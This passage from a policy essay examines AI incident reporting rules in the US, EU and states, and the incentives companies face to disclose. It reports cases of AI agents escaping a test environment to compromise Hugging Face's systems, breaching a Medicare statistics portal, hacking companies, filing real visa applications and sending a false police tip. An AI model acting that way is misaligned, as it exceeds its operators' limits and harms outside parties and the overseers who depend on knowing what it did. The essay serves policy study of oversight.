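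Criminal law is a poor fit for incidents in which an AI agent acted by itself. The main federal hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally gained access without authorization, and Fischer and Presta point out that in these cases nobody clearly did.

The White House has mostly asked for voluntary action. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that commits them to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". In October, after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put an official in charge of designing a way to report them.

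Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance the same week. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and it sets up channels for reporting both.

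This definition is much broader than the one in the state laws. It also differs from the working definition Wei and Heim used in 2025, which depended on whether an event caused harm or could have. A definition based on control is easier to apply early, because staff can check whether an agent went beyond its instructions before anybody knows what damage it did.

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. One bill would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, and another proposal would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that companies are taking precautions. All three state laws let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead if it is at least roughly as strict, but the law firm Davis Polk (2026) found that none existed. The firm also notes that a December 2025 presidential order raised the possibility of federal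 lawsuits against state AI laws.

### Hugging Face, Medicare and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to a reader's comment on CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, stresses that OpenAI spoke up only after Hugging Face had announced the breach.

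OpenAI then published a technical report, notified the AI Office, and let METR, an outside evaluation group, investigate. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by GovAI, an AI governance think tank. Fischer and Presta think EU law's definition of a reportable incident arguably does not cover this one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it does, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

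The Australian case involved a longer delay. An OpenAI agent breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered the breach itself and waited a month before telling the government, in an email to a general public inbox. It apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Fischer and Presta list the case among those that exposed a gap in the rules, which governments are now trying to fill.

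Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed several incidents from its own testing. Its models hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. In another test, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were not compromised. A model also sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay.

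| Incident | Who found it | Time to disclosure | What authorities did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | About five days after detection | California took it to be below the threshold; the AI Office opened an investigation |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI | A month after discovery | Governments are seeking new reporting rules |
| Visa applications | Anthropic | Disclosed in October, after applications in May and August | White House call for immediate disclosure |
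| False police tip | Anthropic, about two months later | Days after detection | Police criticism |

No US or EU law clearly required any of these disclosures, so they are some evidence of candour, though OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent for long in the first case. Google waited longer after its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

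The police tip shows a weakness in laws that count the reporting deadline from discovery. If California's law had covered the tip, Anthropic would probably have met the 15-day deadline, because almost all the delay came before the company noticed. A company that rarely reviews its agents' activity can therefore meet the deadline months after an incident. Arlen's worry about companies that would rather not know applies here. The NRC reduces this problem by withholding credit from plants that missed earlier chances to find a violation, but none of the AI laws does the same.

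OpenAI has since set its own deadlines. It will publish straightforward cases within 6 business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, will take longer, with no fixed limit. Victims have the most urgent need to know about an incident, so the slowest track covers the cases where delay matters most. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, which would help if it also tells the victims.

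### When disclosure leads to an investigation

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

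Companies may conclude that reporting an incident leads to more scrutiny than not reporting it. OpenAI did not formally report a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers revealed the incident in September. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with the company. The incident that OpenAI did report led to an investigation, but by mid-September the RubyGems incident had led only to this contact. In Scholz's model, a company has less reason to cooperate when the regulator watches cooperative companies more closely than evasive ones.

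But this comparison is weak evidence of how the AI Office treats companies that report. The Hugging Face incident was OpenAI's most serious known incident and was already public, so the office would probably have asked questions even if OpenAI had filed nothing.

The RubyGems case also shows why someone has to check what AI companies report. The researchers said OpenAI's agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's records. The supervisor overseeing Southwest accepted the airline's account and let the aircraft fly, and a regulator that accepts every AI company's account could make the same mistake.

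Companies need a reason to accept this scrutiny. The earlier formula for costs that a regulator can't waive applies here, with the concealment penalty C in place of the fine. If L is what disclosure costs a company in other ways, such as lawyers, lawsuits and lost customers, and p is the chance that somebody else exposes the incident, reporting is cheaper when

L < pC/(1 − p).

The table gives the largest L at which a company still gains by reporting. It uses the maximum penalties and assumes that the law clearly covers the incident. The last column applies the EU's 3 percent to a company with $10 billion in turnover.

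| Chance of exposure | C = $1 million | C = $3 million | C = $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 million | $3 million | $300 million |
| 20% | $250,000 | $750,000 | $75 million |
| 2% | $20,000 | $61,000 | $6.1 million |

The state penalties could easily be too small to outweigh the cost of a single lawsuit or investigation. The EU's maximum penalty is large enough to do so for most incidents that outsiders have some chance of discovering, so the EU's information requests need not deter reporting. That depends on companies believing that the Commission will penalise silence. The unclear definition of a serious incident makes this harder to believe, because a company can say that it did not think it had to report.

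The AI Office could follow the NRC's example and ask companies questions without treating their answers as admissions of guilt. It would then question them about unreported incidents at least as closely as about reported ones, and penalise false answers more heavily than the incidents themselves.

### Near misses, safe harbours and shared findings

Reformers disagree about which part of the problem to fix first. GovAI wants to change what companies must report and what happens afterwards. It recommends seven changes:

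- Mandatory reporting should cover near misses.
- It should cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
- Independent investigators should examine the most serious incidents and near misses.
- It should be easier to tell whose agent did something.
- The law should say which data developers must keep.
- Regulators should try out safe harbours, legal provisions that limit penalties or liability, to encourage early and candid reports.
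- Developers should have to plan fixes, regulators should check that they make them, and the industry should share the lessons.

In California, a duty to report near misses would have covered Hugging Face. It could also produce many trivial reports if legislators define near misses badly. Near-miss reporting is usually voluntary in other industries. Denmark made some of it compulsory for air traffic controllers, but also gave them strong protection.

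The safe harbour is the hardest part to design. State regulators have little to waive, because the state laws set no fine for the incident itself. They could promise not to use a report to prove that a company broke its own framework, but lawsuits and publicity probably worry companies more. Hoefer makes the same point about candid reports, which would be valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor because they describe what engineers knew and when.

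An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, recommended protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrow version would bar plaintiffs from using the report as evidence but let them sue with other evidence, much like the use immunity that NASA's reporting system gives pilots. A broader version would shield the company from liability for the incident itself, so Hugging Face or the Australian government would have to cover their own losses from someone else's experiment.

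The same proposal includes a kind of bond, which companies would pay in advance and get back in stages as long as they took part in good faith. Suppose a company deposits $10 million and recovers $2 million a year. If it hides an incident in the second year, it could lose the remaining $8 million without a prosecutor having to win a case. Somebody would still have to discover the concealment and decide whether the company had acted in good faith.

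Industry groups prefer to share information among themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. None of these three categories specifically covers a model that acts beyond its developer's instructions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, describes the agreement but found the details of how the companies use it unclear. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum acknowledges that frontier AI risks include loss of control and argues for getting timely, usable information to the right people.

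A working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted a newer proposal, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Linux Foundation published in 2026. Organisations that develop or deploy AI could join, and governments would be "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, points out in CircleID's article that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, a public body that neither competes with nor punishes the people who report to it.

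Accascina would keep reports confidential but publish the lessons by default. Otherwise members would learn from one another's mistakes while everyone else repeated them, as happened before the 1974 crash near Dulles. He also wants other countries and public institutions involved from the start. He says the internet's address system needed about twenty years to gain international legitimacy because its founders waited to involve them.

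SAFE would need a way to make its members keep their promises. The nuclear industry's INPO had the backing of insurers and the NRC, but the SAFE proposal has neither. Members would benefit mostly from learning what others report, and a company could do that while contributing little.

Others want stronger penalties. Koch and two other critics of voluntary oversight argue that companies policing themselves will share only what they want to. New York and Illinois have already tripled the maximum penalty for repeat violations. But a penalty for not reporting only affects incidents that companies have to report, and Fischer and Presta could find no agent breakout that clearly met the states' definition. Even with a $100 million penalty, OpenAI would not have had to tell California about the Hugging Face incident. Legislators would have to widen the definition before stronger penalties could apply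 to such incidents.

### How far the aviation model fits

NASA can hide a pilot's identity because it receives more than 10,000 reports a month from thousands of crews, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. If California's annual summary mentioned an unreleased model that sent applications to a government website, readers would know which company had trained it. Removing names would not protect companies much, so they would need limits on how others can use their reports.

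The field also draws on a small pool of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to implementing California's law, lists a large group of contributors. Since working on it, one has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Regulators need people who understand the technology, and such people are scarce. But the Southwest case showed that disclosure can go wrong when the people on both sides know each other too well.

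AI incidents are harder for outsiders to detect than aviation incidents. Controllers and radar can see an aircraft without the pilot's help, as a reader commenting on CircleID's article notes. Hugging Face did notice the intrusion itself, and independent researchers exposed RubyGems, so the reader's claim that the public learned of AI incidents only when companies chose to speak is somewhat too pessimistic. Outsiders can sometimes see what an agent does on their own systems, where the chance of exposure may be 50 percent. They cannot see what it does inside the developer's network, where most near misses happen and the chance of exposure may be close to zero.

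Better records could narrow this gap. Under the federal guidance, developers should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and, before restarting a system, reconstruct what their agents did. Such logs would be like flight recorders, with the advantage that they can capture the text an agent produced as well as its actions. An airline's regulator can check a flight recorder against radar data, but an AI regulator would usually have only the developer's logs. Someone independent therefore has to be able to inspect them, as the NRC's resident inspectors read a plant's records.

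AI companies also have different motives from pilots. A pilot can help protect a licence by spending a few minutes on a report to NASA, whereas an AI company that reports an incident can lose customers, face lawsuits and help its competitors. Evidence from pollution and cartels suggests that companies disclose mainly when they expect somebody else to expose them. Legislators also seem unlikely to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. Immunity would be easier to defend for employees, who risk their careers by speaking up and have much less power than a company.

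### Protecting employees who speak up

Two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, the company fired three safety researchers. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. The researchers deny this and say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs. One had been a point of contact for an independent evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident, and another says he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Koch's article sides with the researchers, but the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals may make colleagues hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions.

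California's law would not clearly protect such conversations. It bars retaliation against "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can take concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law does not list outside evaluators, although the accord commits companies to working with one. An engineer who notices something odd in the logs but has no safety role may also fall outside the definition and have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

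Within those limits the protection is substantial. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the concerns with directors every quarter. An employee who sues only has to show that speaking up contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Judges deciding whether to order temporary relief must consider how the punishment may discourage colleagues from speaking up.

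Illinois copied the internal channel and the ban on retaliation but left out the provisions on lawsuits, and its act creates no right to sue. New York's act has no whistleblower protections, as Davis Polk notes. The penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million don't cover retaliation in any of the three states.

Nuclear workers are better protected, because the NRC can fine a plant for retaliation or send it a public letter like the one about Watts Bar. No AI regulator has an explicit power to send such a letter. New York's office can write further reporting rules but has no employee protections to enforce. OpenAI now lets any employee flag a suspected incident and appeal to senior leaders if others decide not to disclose it. An employee who loses that appeal would still have to decide whether to go to the authorities.
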